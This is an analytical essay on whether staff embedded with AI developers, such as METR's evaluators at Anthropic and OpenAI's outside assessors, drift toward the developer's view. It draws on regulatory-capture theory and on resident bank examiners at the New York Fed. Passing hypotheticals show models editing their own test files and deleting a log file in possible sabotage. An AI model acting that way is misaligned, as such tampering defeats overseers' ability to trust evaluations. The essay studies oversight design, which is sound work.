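# Do Staff Who Link AI Developers to Regulators, Auditors and Users Come to Share the Developer's Interests?

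## Who boundary-spanning staff are, and what capture and drift mean

Boundary-spanning staff carry information and requests between an organisation and outsiders. Most large companies have some, and so do the agencies that inspect them. AI developers, the companies that build and train advanced AI models, have recently begun to host an unusual kind, who are employed by an outside evaluator. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began hosting six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for danger. The six have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to UA.News'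 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR still employs the six and will publish their findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication.

One of these evaluators works on the public's behalf but sits at Anthropic's desk, uses Anthropic's laptop and takes most questions to Anthropic's staff. The worry is that after a year or two the evaluator will come to see risks roughly as the company does, and report accordingly, without any bribe or threat. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from older trades such as banking and auditing.

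### Who employs them, and whom they face

One of several jobs on this boundary is that of the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its systems or staff. It helps to sort these jobs by who pays the salary and who is on the other side.

| Employer | Typical role | Whom they deal with | Whom they are meant to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Examiner, inspector, tester at a government AI institute | The developer's engineers, safety staff and lawyers | The public |
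| An outside body | Embedded evaluator, auditor | The developer's risk teams; regulators and readers of the findings | The public, or whoever relies on the audit |
| The developer | Policy staff | Regulators and legislators | The developer |
| The developer | Safety and assurance staff | Auditors and evaluators | The developer, and in some posts the public too |
| The developer | Staff who handle complaints and data requests | Users | The developer, and in some posts the user too |

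A single evaluation can involve boundary-spanning staff at both the developer and the outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, speaks for the programme in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics. The assessors carry information out of OpenAI, and an assurance lead manages what information they get and explains the arrangement to everyone else.

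### What the job involves, and why both sides distrust it

Organisation theorists wrote about these roles long before AI auditing began. *Boundary Spanners As Organizational Communicators*, by McDaniel, summarises an influential 1977 account by Aldrich and Herker, along with much of the related literature. Aldrich and Herker split the work into two functions. One is external representation, which means speaking for the organisation to outsiders. The other is information processing, in which the boundary spanner takes in far more information than the organisation could handle, picks out what matters, condenses it and sends it to the people who need it.

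Information processing matters more for the question of drift, because it involves what Aldrich and Herker call "uncertainty absorption". When information is too complex to pass on as it stands and too messy to reduce to numbers, the boundary spanner draws inferences from it and passes on only those. Colleagues inside the organization never see the original information, and they tend to accept the version they get. Aldrich and Herker thought boundary staff get their power from this.

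Embedded evaluation is close to a pure case of boundary-spanning work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the material and give the public "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. This seems sensible, but if an evaluator's judgement shifts, outsiders have little to check it against.

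The literature contains a second awkward fact. Tushman, who studied research laboratories in the 1970s and 1980s, found that each unit develops its own norms, values, sense of time and technical shorthand, and he argued that messages degrade as they cross from one unit to another. With Scanlan he concluded that only people who understand the shorthand on both sides can carry information across well. An evaluator who never learns to think like the developer's engineers will probably miss things. The skill the job requires therefore looks, from outside, a good deal like the change of heart that people fear. (Most of this research concerned staff inside firms who broadly wanted the same project to succeed. Keller and Holland, also in McDaniel's review, found in 1975 that where the two organisations' goals conflict, boundary staff can come under strong and contradictory pressures, which is nearer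 to the position of an overseer.)

In a 1976 handbook chapter, Adams described how boundary-spanning work affects trust. Boundary staff work at a physical and psychological distance from their employer and have to be sensitive to what outsiders want and believe, so the employer starts to doubt their loyalty and watches them closely. Outsiders doubt their credibility because they speak for another organisation. McDaniel reports Adams's conclusion that boundary staff have to overcome both problems at once.

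METR's team attracted both kinds of suspicion almost immediately. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from the six because it fears leaks, as METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its own question with an unqualified no, partly because METR itself disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies".

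Gyges's essay appeared on 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced that the team had started, so it cannot be evidence of what embedding does to people, though Gyges may be right about the ties. According to Adams, boundary staff attract suspicion simply by holding the post. Distrust of evaluators is therefore weak evidence that their loyalties have changed.

### Capture

This fear is usually called regulatory capture, which means that oversight comes to serve the overseen industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was thinking mainly of protection from competitors. An industry with enough political power gets the state to control entry, for instance through a licence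 that only established firms can afford. This kind of capture tends to produce too much regulation and to aim it at the wrong people.

Later writers widened the term to cover rules that are too weak or not enforced, but they also tried to stop people from using it for any outcome they dislike. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review for the consensus that capture requires industry influence on the policy process. Building on that review and other work, the paper defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through a particular mechanism. This definition excludes bad rules that officials wrote without industry influence and good rules that industry successfully lobbied for.

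Carpenter and Moss proposed a stricter test in 2014. Anyone who alleges capture has to state what the public interest was and show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

Suppose an embedded evaluator's reports grow milder over a year. The public interest is easy to state, since outsiders should learn of dangerous behaviour in a model before the developer releases it. Comparing how the evaluator described similar incidents in the first and twelfth months could show a shift. But an allegation of capture would probably fail on intent. Carpenter and Moss's intent condition seems to be met if the developer pushed out a tougher evaluator to make room for this one, but not if the developer's staff were simply clever, friendly and nearby, even though the public is just as badly informed in both cases.

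### Drift

Drift is a change over time in one person's judgement or loyalty towards the organisation they deal with. It needs a separate term from capture, which is an outcome, because either can occur without the other. A legislature can severely weaken a safety law under industry pressure while every inspector stays as strict as before. An inspector can also become lenient without any effect on policy if other staff at the agency catch the errors.

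Drift is harder to demonstrate than people who allege it usually assume. A single lenient report is not enough, because leniency can have several other causes. The evidence must show that the same person judged comparable facts at two different times and reached a more favourable conclusion the second time, and that differences in the facts do not explain the change.

Selection is leniency that comes from who gets the job, who gets invited back and who stays. OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the outside research teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company with that power could fill the role with lenient people, whose views might not change at all while they hold it. Having the power does not prove that a company used it this way. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme falls short of what Sam Altman, its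 chief executive, had promised, but still calls the four assessors credible partners.

Lack of power can make the public record just as mild. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. At its level of access, it needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to CNA. If it published a bland review, readers could not tell whether it had found no problems or had not been allowed to publish them.

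Justified learning is a change of view that the person is right to make. For example, an evaluator might at first report every instance of a model editing its own test files as attempted sabotage, then report far fewer by the sixth month, having learned that some tasks instruct the model to edit those files. The evaluator has moved towards the developer's view because that view was correct. Wei and colleagues make the same allowance for policy, calling some industry participation both inevitable and desirable because it gives regulators expertise and a clearer view of the industry. A rough way to tell learning from drift is to ask whether the evaluator can give the reason for the change, and whether a competent stranger with the same facts and no friends at the company would accept it. This test is hard to apply in practice because the stranger often cannot get the facts.

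Ordinary loyalty to an employer is different from drift. Ahmad told NPR that OpenAI was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". In the same HeadTopics repost, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, described the assessors' access as very narrow. Their disagreement is not evidence for or against drift, because Ahmad works for OpenAI and presenting its programme favourably is a normal part of such a post. The distinction is harder to draw when a developer hires someone specifically to raise objections, because that employee owes the company both loyalty and some opposition.

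The distinctions matter in practice because a remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. They cover independence (no ownership by the developer, no other significant business with it, no payment that depends on the findings), a range of evaluating organisations, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of senior employees. These conditions mostly address selection and lack of power. None of them limits how long an evaluator may stay, and the closest they come to addressing drift is a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. The signatories say the list is incomplete.

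### What researchers have studied in AI

Research on capture in AI has mostly concerned influence on policy. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about how AI companies try to shape regulation in the United States, and sorted the answers using a list of 15 mechanisms. Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and the selective release of information in 9. Influence through status, where officials defer to people they look up to, came up in 7.

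These figures show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it matters. An expert who watches legislation will notice lobbying more readily than a slow change in one official's sympathies. The framework covers such a change under what the literature calls cultural capture (capture through shared identity, status and relationships), and it includes industry influence on private overseers such as auditors. Wei and colleagues list possible remedies for each mechanism, but for group identity they only call for more research.

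In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted a pattern. The most common involved narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and the evasion or contentious reading of existing law. They also discuss the revolving door, the movement of staff between overseers and the companies they oversee. News coverage can reveal public campaigns and job changes, but it is unlikely to reveal that an evaluator has started giving a developer the benefit of the doubt, because no one announces it.

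Neither team followed individuals over time, so neither can say whether anyone drifted. To detect drift, a study would need to record how evaluators judge a fixed set of incidents when they arrive, ask them to judge comparable incidents a year or two later, and do the same with similar people who stayed outside. It would also need to track those who left, because if the strictest evaluators quit, the average judgment would become more lenient even if nobody's views changed. For METR's team at Anthropic, the time to take the first measurement was autumn 2026.

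## Five explanations of leniency and what each predicts

Suppose someone repeated that first measurement a year later and found an embedded team reporting fewer problems on comparable facts. The evaluators might have struck a bargain with the developer, or they might be hoping for jobs there. A year of working alongside the developer's staff might have changed how they see the company's work. They might have had a stake in favorable findings from the start, which influenced how they read the evidence. Or the stricter evaluators might have left. These explanations predict different evidence, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

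### A bargain

Economists usually analyse this kind of bargain using a model with three parties. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, final version 1986) describes a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In a restaurant, for example, the owner is the principal, the maître d' is the supervisor and the waiter is the agent. Tirole also gives an example from his own field, where the economics profession is the principal, the PhD adviser is the supervisor and the student is the agent. In AI evaluation, the public is the principal, the evaluator is the supervisor and the developer is the agent.

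If the supervisor and the agent can't make side deals, the principal can get honest reports by paying the supervisor a flat salary, because a supervisor who earns the same whatever the report contains gains nothing by lying. Tirole then allows hidden transfers, which are favours that the principal can't see or can't prove. For example, an engineer samples a worker's output and counts the faulty pieces, and the principal would like to pay the worker less for each fault. The engineer and the worker do better if the engineer under-reports the faults and they split the pay the worker would have lost. In Tirole's most extreme case, the principal learns nothing from the supervisor, whatever the salary, and so wouldn't hire one. The result is less extreme if the principal can observe something else that tracks quality.

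*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988; journal version 1991) applies the idea to a regulated monopoly. The firm knows whether its technology is efficient, and Congress doesn't. An efficient firm that passes for an inefficient one keeps extra money. A regulatory agency investigates and learns either the truth or nothing. It can't invent evidence, but it can hide what it learned by claiming to have found nothing. This fits AI evaluation fairly well, because an evaluator would struggle to fabricate an incident of sabotage but could quite easily call an investigation inconclusive.

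The firm will pay for that silence, up to the amount it would lose from disclosure. Some of the value leaks away on the road, because favours carry legal risk, because officials would rather have cash than dinners, and because many of them care about public service. Congress can block the deal by paying the agency enough extra for the damaging finding. A simplified version of Laffont and Tirole's condition, with the risk of punishment written out separately, is that the supervisor reports truthfully if

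w + pF ≥ kΔ

Here w is the reward for reporting the bad news, p is the chance that someone discovers a concealment, F is the penalty for concealment, Δ is what the agent gains from it, and k is the share of that gain that reaches the supervisor.

In an invented example, concealment is worth $10 million to a developer and 2% of that reaches the evaluator, so the temptation is $200,000. With no reward for bad news and a penalty of $500,000, the detection rate p has to be at least 0.4, which is high for findings that only a handful of people have ever seen. A reward of $100,000 would lower the required rate to 0.2, and so would halving the developer's gain. If the gain were $100 million, the temptation would be $2 million, and even certain detection would not be enough because the penalty would be smaller than the temptation.

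The supervisor's share needn't be money. Laffont and Tirole think cash bribes are uncommon, and they list other forms it can take: a future job, friendship, a company's choice not to criticise the agency in public, and help through politicians who have influence over the agency.

Their main remedy is to lower the stakes. In the model, Congress gives the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, which leaves less money to hide but makes production less efficient. An AI regulator could do something similar by attaching graded consequences to a bad finding, since a developer has less reason to suppress a report that delays a release by two weeks than one that cancels it. Milder consequences would also deter less. Laffont and Tirole also show that a well-designed scheme produces no bribes at all, although the precautions leave society worse off than if bribery were impossible. The absence of bribes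 is therefore poor evidence that nobody was tempted.

Rewarding bad news can leave good regulators unpaid. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private AI regulators that a government licenses and pays. AI companies in the model see how much a regulator has invested in detection before they decide how safely to behave. If the government pays only for catches, a regulator good enough to deter unsafe behavior catches nothing and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The model covers effort, not bribery, and has not been tested against data. Still, it is a reason to rely more on p and F than on w, which requires someone to carry out backchecks (independent second checks on a sample of findings).

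If a bargain with the developer explains the leniency, the evaluator knows the truth and is hiding it. Private notes and early drafts should then be harsher than the published report, leniency should be greatest where the developer has most to lose, and reports should become harsher soon after backchecks begin. Shorter postings should also reduce leniency. Tirole argues that long relationships make side deals easier to enforce, and he explains the use of consulting firms and mobile corps of civil servants partly as a response to this.

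### Career hopes

The prospect of a future job should be treated separately because it can lead to leniency without any agreement. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US Assistant Secretary of Defense, who warned that officers who were too tough on contractors might damage their chances of a second career. An officer can work this out alone, and the contractor may never know it was favoured.

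De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a company might prefer to reward a lenient regulator with a job rather than a bribe. Bribes are secret, so other regulators can't tell whether the company keeps its promises. But when a lenient regulator moves to a well-paid post, everyone still at the agency can see that the company rewards leniency.

On this explanation, leniency should be concentrated among evaluators who could realistically get a job at the developer. Someone a year from retirement should be as strict as ever, and a new ban on moving to the developer should make the people it covers write tougher reports, even if their friendships there stay the same. Researchers have tried a related test on patent examiners and credit-rating analysts by comparing their decisions with where they later worked. These comparisons can't show on their own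 that job prospects cause leniency, since a person who joins a company may have thought well of it all along. Job prospects can also make evaluators stricter, because a developer that wants to hire the sharpest evaluators will notice the ones who find problems.

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a former overseer can't work for the companies they oversaw. De Chiara and Schwarz find that a rule which depends on what the regulator reported is usually more efficient than a blanket ban. For example, an evaluator who published serious criticism might be free to move at once, while one who cleared the company would have to wait. Some people would probably be tempted to criticise without good grounds, particularly where severity is a matter of opinion. Blanket bans have drawbacks too. Laffont and Tirole point to the tight market for managerial expertise in regulated industries.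 Few people can evaluate frontier AI models, and a long ban could put many of them off the work.

### Socialisation

Socialisation means that an evaluator, after long contact with a developer, no longer sees a problem that an evaluator influenced by a bargain or career hopes would see but keep quiet about. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, gives the best-known account. He tries to explain why American financial regulators spent two decades adopting policies that banks favoured, often over strong objections, when many of them seem to have believed the policies were good for the public. He describes three channels.

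The first is identity, by which he means that regulators more readily accept positions from people they see as part of their own group. In the experiments he cites, participants favoured their own group even when researchers had sorted them on trivial or random grounds. In one study, they gave members of their group more money and, most importantly for oversight, were less likely to punish them. In another, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random.

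Kwak also recounts an anecdote from 2010, when staff from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. A company executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the bureau. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's regulator. Kwak adds that the main regulator of a large institution typically keeps a group of employees on site. The speaker may only have meant "I'm based in this building".

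Identity also includes how overseers see their job. Kwak contrasts a regulator who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets with one who sees herself as defending the little guy against large corporations. Both may want ordinary people to be better off, but the steward will be more open to a bank's argument that late fees lower the overall cost of credit.

The second channel is status. People defer to those of higher status even when that status has nothing to do with the question. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their results on a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and other players offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak notes that status matters most when people find it hard to learn for themselves. Evaluators examining an unreleased model are often in this position, because the engineers who built it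 know far more about it than any visitor can.

The third channel, relationships, works through social networks. Kwak imagines an agency employee who identifies firmly as a civil servant and distrusts a bank's lawyer, but whose children go to the same school as the lawyer's. Their regular contact can influence the employee even if the employee doesn't feel they are on the same side. The social ties METR disclosed existed before its team was embedded at Anthropic, so embedding could add to those ties but did not create them.

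The experiments mostly involve small sums and artificial groups, and they don't follow any regulator over time. Kwak thinks that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because a regulator who adopts the industry's view can nearly always give a respectable reason for it. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), a blog post about his chapter on cultural capture, he says the hard part of writing the chapter was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". Researchers have been slow to develop ways to measure cultural capture. A systematic review, *Cultural capture among regulators*, found seven descriptions and ten mechanisms across the 39 works it covered. It reduces them to five concepts (closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks) and proposes 33 behaviours that researchers could look for.

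Comparing systems with different amounts of contact might be more informative. An article in ProMarket applies Kwak's channels to competition officials and finds the conditions for all three in the United States. It rates the risk as somewhat lower in the European Union, partly because private antitrust practitioners rarely move into public office there. However, the article compares only risk factors. Supporting Kwak's theory would also require evidence that American officials decide similar cases more leniently than European ones.

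Leniency from socialisation should grow with time and contact, and it should appear even in people who would never take a job at the developer. It should be greatest for ambiguous incidents, where sympathy can most easily affect judgement. Penalties for concealment should do little to reduce it, because the evaluator isn't knowingly concealing anything. Rotation should help more, as should regular time back at the evaluator's own organisation and review of the evidence by colleagues who don't meet the developer's staff. But rotation also loses knowledge, and newcomers who don't understand the system will miss things whatever their loyalties.

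### Self-serving judgement

People can also be lenient even when they are new to the company and have no friends there. Someone who would benefit from a conclusion tends to demand less evidence to accept it than to reject it, usually without noticing. Psychologists have studied this in experiments with professional auditors.

Suppose a model deletes a log file during a test, and the transcript is consistent with either sabotage or clumsy tidying. An evaluator whose organisation needs access to the next model might report the incident only if the evidence rules out tidying, while an evaluator with no such need might report it unless the evidence rules out sabotage. Both standards are reasonable and both evaluators are sincere, but only the second will report this incident. An organisation's interests can also make its evaluators more severe. For example, a nonprofit whose donors worry about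 AI may find alarming results easier to believe.

A related problem can arise even when an evaluator has no stake in the outcome. Kwak describes the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's idea of "information capture", in which interest groups flood a regulator with complex material. An evaluator who reads mostly what the developer supplies may reach the developer's conclusion because they never saw the material supporting a different one.

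Self-serving judgement should appear in the first file an evaluator reads and then stay roughly constant, so it may involve no drift. The same evaluators should become stricter if a public fund starts paying them instead of the developer. The bias should also be smaller where the facts are clear. Sensible remedies include writing down what counts as a serious incident before seeing any results, and having someone with nothing at stake reread a sample of files. Appeals to integrity will probably achieve little, since the evaluator already feels honest.

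### Selection

Selection can have a large effect. Suppose incident severity follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and each evaluator reports every incident above a personal threshold. An evaluator with a threshold of 1.0 reports 15.9% of incidents, but only 9.7% if the threshold rises to 1.3. A reader who saw adverse reports fall by almost two-fifths would naturally suspect that the evaluator had become more lenient.

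Now suppose evaluators' thresholds never change but vary from person to person, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A developer considers four candidates and chooses the most lenient. The highest of four random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about one standard deviation above the mean, so the chosen evaluator has a threshold of about 1.3. Adverse reports fall as far as before, so leniency alone can't prove drift.

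The developer in this example can see each candidate's threshold, which is unrealistic. If it instead relies on past reports that have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true thresholds, the person it picks will have a threshold of about 1.15 on average and will report roughly 12.5% of incidents. Selection therefore still has about half the effect when the information is fairly poor. The average threshold can also shift without the developer choosing anyone. If the strictest half of a large team resign in frustration, the average among those who remain is about 1.24.

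A shift of this size is hard to detect from report counts. An observer would need about 450 incidents from each period to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 15.9% from one of 9.7% at the usual 5% significance level. A small embedded team may never judge that many. Asking evaluators to grade the severity of the same set of cases would reveal more with far fewer cases.

If selection is the explanation, evaluators should already be lenient on the day they arrive, and more lenient than the candidates the developer turned down. The remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose evaluators, perhaps by lot from a qualified pool, and to record who was refused and who left early. OpenAI's power to approve members of outside teams matters because it allows this kind of selection. Rotation doesn't help, and if the developer approves the replacements, frequent rotation gives it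 more chances to choose.

### Telling the explanations apart

A rotation scheme could help tell most of these explanations apart if it were designed to do so. For example, an agency could move an evaluator to a second developer after two years. At several points, it could ask the evaluator to grade old case files in private, with no consequences for anyone.

| Explanation | First weeks | After two years | First weeks at the second developer | Private grades after two years |
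|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain | Strict | Lenient | Strict | Strict |
| Career hopes | Lenient if a job already looks likely | Lenient, especially close to a move | Lenient if this developer might hire them | Strict |
| Socialisation | Strict | Lenient | Stricter, unless the loyalty is to the whole industry | Lenient |
| Self-serving judgement | Lenient | Lenient | Lenient if the stake is similar | Lenient where the evaluator has a stake |
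| Selection | Lenient | Lenient | Lenient | Lenient |

The private grades are the most useful part because they distinguish evaluators who hide harsher judgments from those who sincerely hold lenient ones. They would not distinguish socialisation from justified learning, because both make an evaluator sincerely lenient, so someone would still have to check the evaluator's reasons for being lenient.

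Real cases will be harder to classify, because one arrangement can produce leniency in several ways. Kwak counts 148 former employees of financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Movement on that scale gives officials a reason to please future employers. Kwak stresses that it also makes regulators and lobbyists the same people at different points in their careers, which encourages each group to identify with the other. A finding that future lobbyists had been lenient regulators would fit career hopes, socialisation and selection about equally well.

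### Intermediaries, and the case for closeness

Tirole's supervisor reports directly to the principal, but AI evaluators are often further removed from the principal. In 2017 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal proposed a model with a regulator who makes the rules, a target who has to follow them, and an intermediary, such as an auditor or certifier, who works between the two. Regulators rely on intermediaries for expertise and access they lack, so a target that wins over the intermediary can influence a regulator it has never met. If officials learn about an AI model's risks mainly from embedded evaluators, a change in six evaluators' judgement could alter what a whole government believes, even if each official is as sceptical as before.

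In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the classic argument against keeping evaluators at a distance. They argued that regulators should generally begin with persuasion and escalate to penalties when a company doesn't respond, which takes repeated contact. A company that trusts its inspector will disclose problems early, and an inspector who knows the company can tell an honest mistake from a deliberate violation. Closeness can therefore improve both what the regulator knows and how well the company complies.

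Suppose, in the selection example, that an outside evaluator with a threshold of 1.0 sees 40% of a developer's incidents, while an embedded evaluator whose threshold has risen to 1.3 sees 90%. Out of 1,000 incidents, the outsider reports about 63 and the insider about 87. The insider is more lenient but still reports more incidents to the public, including more than twice as many of the worst ones. With these thresholds, the insider reports more as long as embedding raises the share of incidents seen by a factor of more than about 1.6. Nobody knows the real figures for AI developers, and which evaluator reports more also depends on whether the insider's threshold stops rising at 1.3.

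Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. They warned that standard protections, such as rotating staff and limiting discretion, reduce cooperation as well as capture. Their solution, tripartism, was to bring in a public interest group with access to all the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations and the same power as the regulator to take a company to court.

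Laffont and Tirole's model suggests some care over which group to invite. Their monopoly pollutes, and the local environmentalists want it to produce less. When Congress is poorly informed about the firm's technology, output falls, so the environmentalists also gain if the agency hides what it knows. Both groups therefore push the agency to hide information, and stronger environmentalists make the firm richer. (This result assumes that Congress can't shut the firm down.) Consumers in the model want high output, which requires accurate information, so they have no reason to corrupt the agency. Laffont and Tirole add that groups may help if they bring their own information and check the agency. For an AI evaluation, this would favour a third party that gains when findings come out, such as customers who will rely on the AI model, over a rival developer whose systems have the same flaw.

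## Bank examiners stationed inside large US banks

Government examiners have worked inside the largest American banks for decades. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to them, according to Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, whose comments Global Security Mag published on 16 October 2026. Banking offers evidence that AI evaluation doesn't have yet, including a candid internal review, 46 hours of secret recordings and fifteen years of ratings. This evidence includes many signs of deference to banks, but there is much less evidence that particular examiners changed.

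### How resident examination works

Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise state-chartered banks alongside state agencies, and the Federal Reserve also oversees the parent companies of large banks.

A resident examiner works for one of these agencies and draws a public salary, but has a desk at the bank. In 2012 the team from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had its own floor at Goldman Sachs, according to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. Examiners meet managers and read internal documents, and the law requires the bank to provide more if they ask.

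At the New York Fed, colleagues vet an examiner's conclusions, and lawyers and senior officers can change them before the bank learns of them. The findings then stay confidential, partly because news of a problem could start a run on the bank.

The New York Fed reorganised these teams in 2011. Until then, "relationship managers" had worked inside the banks and called in specialists for in-depth reviews. The relationship managers became business-line specialists, who were supposed to learn how the bank made its money. Specialists in risks such as credit or legal compliance moved into the banks as well. Each answered both to a boss in their speciality and to the senior Fed official at the bank.

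American regulators spend billions of dollars a year on confidential supervision, on the premise that examiners learn things markets can't see. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), who work within the Federal Reserve System, write that there is little direct evidence on whether they do. The case for placing staff close to a company is that they see more than outsiders, but even in banking, researchers have barely measured how much more.

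### Deference inside the New York Fed

In spring 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim to find out why its supervisors had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, had eight senior staff members to help him. He interviewed dozens of employees and could ask anyone anything. His report was meant to stay secret, which probably made people franker. In 2011 a commission investigating the crisis released it with hundreds of other documents.

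Staff told Beim that they were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers used consensus and layers of vetting to weaken findings. Some complained that relationship managers acted as gatekeepers and protected their banks. Resident examiners depended on the bankers' goodwill, and many thought "a non-confrontational style" made the work go better, according to Bloomberg News' account of the report. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

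Friendships with bankers would normally take longer than three weeks to change an examiner's judgement, so the supervisor may have been describing existing office habits that newcomers picked up from colleagues. The remark is ambiguous, and Beim put it in a footnote. The review also relied on interviews held after a disaster, when staff had reason to blame the culture, and it had no comparison group of examiners who worked away from the banks.

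In an earlier study for the New York Fed, in 1997, Beim recommended that examiners spend more time understanding each bank's business and monitor it continuously instead of once at the end of the year. Beim (2014) told the Senate that this study had significantly affected how the Fed conducted examinations. Twelve years after the study, he found that examiners were too deferential, which he attributed partly to the natural wish to stay on good terms with people one sees every day. Continuous monitoring makes that kind of deference harder to avoid because it keeps examiners in regular contact with the bank's staff, though this doesn't prove that it caused the deference Beim found.

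His 2009 report urged the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up, even at the risk of getting "disruptive personalities". Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, joined the Fed on 31 October 2011 as one of the new risk specialists and was stationed at Goldman Sachs. She soon began taping meetings because what she saw worried her and she wanted a record in case of a dispute.

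One set of recordings concerns a January 2012 deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Banco Santander. Goldman temporarily took ownership of some shares in Santander's Brazilian subsidiary, which helped Santander show that it had met a new capital requirement early. Michael Silva, who led the Fed team at Goldman, put Goldman's fee at $40 million and called the deal "legal but shady". He wanted to challenge it, but told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in".

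Silva clearly hadn't come to see the deal as Goldman did. He lacked the authority to stop it, or at least his superiors thought so. Some of his colleagues are more likely to have sympathized with the bank. One worried that hard questions would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future, although the bank had to answer the Fed's questions anyway. Segarra suggested that Goldman might have skipped the money-laundering checks in the Fed's guidance, a lapse that could have given the team a stronger basis for acting, but the group ignored her.

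Segarra's main job was to find out whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. A Goldman executive had told examiners there was "no one policy per se", and the executive in charge of conflicts said the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. In April 2012 compliance specialists stationed at other banks heard Segarra's evidence and agreed that Goldman's policies fell short, according to Segarra and another examiner who was there.

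In May, while Segarra was off sick, a business-line specialist pointed out that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Silva then pressed Segarra to say that the bank had a policy but needed to improve it dramatically. She offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it. She would not change it herself, and a week later Silva fired her.

The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra solely for poor performance, not for raising concerns about any institution. Goldman says it has long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts, and that Segarra had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there. ProPublica found some support for complaints about her manner in the recordings, where she sometimes interrupted people and could be blunt. Two people with experience as compliance examiners told ProPublica that the code of conduct didn't meet the Fed's guidance. Segarra sued for retaliation.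 A judge dismissed the case in 2014 because the facts didn't fit the statute she had used, and an appeals court upheld that ruling in 2015, so no court has decided why she lost her job.

Segarra did not drift in her seven months at Goldman. Most of the pressure documented in the recordings came from her own employer. Her manager told her to use the word "definitely" less and to be more "relational", nearly the opposite of what Beim had recommended. Her departure is an example of selection, because the team lost a strict examiner. The recordings begin after the colleagues who stayed had settled in, so they can't show whether those colleagues had ever been stricter.

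### Measuring leniency in ratings and careers

A single team can't show how common leniency is. Comparing regulators across many banks is difficult too, because a bank chooses its regulator when it chooses its charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after its previous regulators began scrutinising its property appraisals and some of its loans. A regulator might therefore look lenient because of the banks it attracts.

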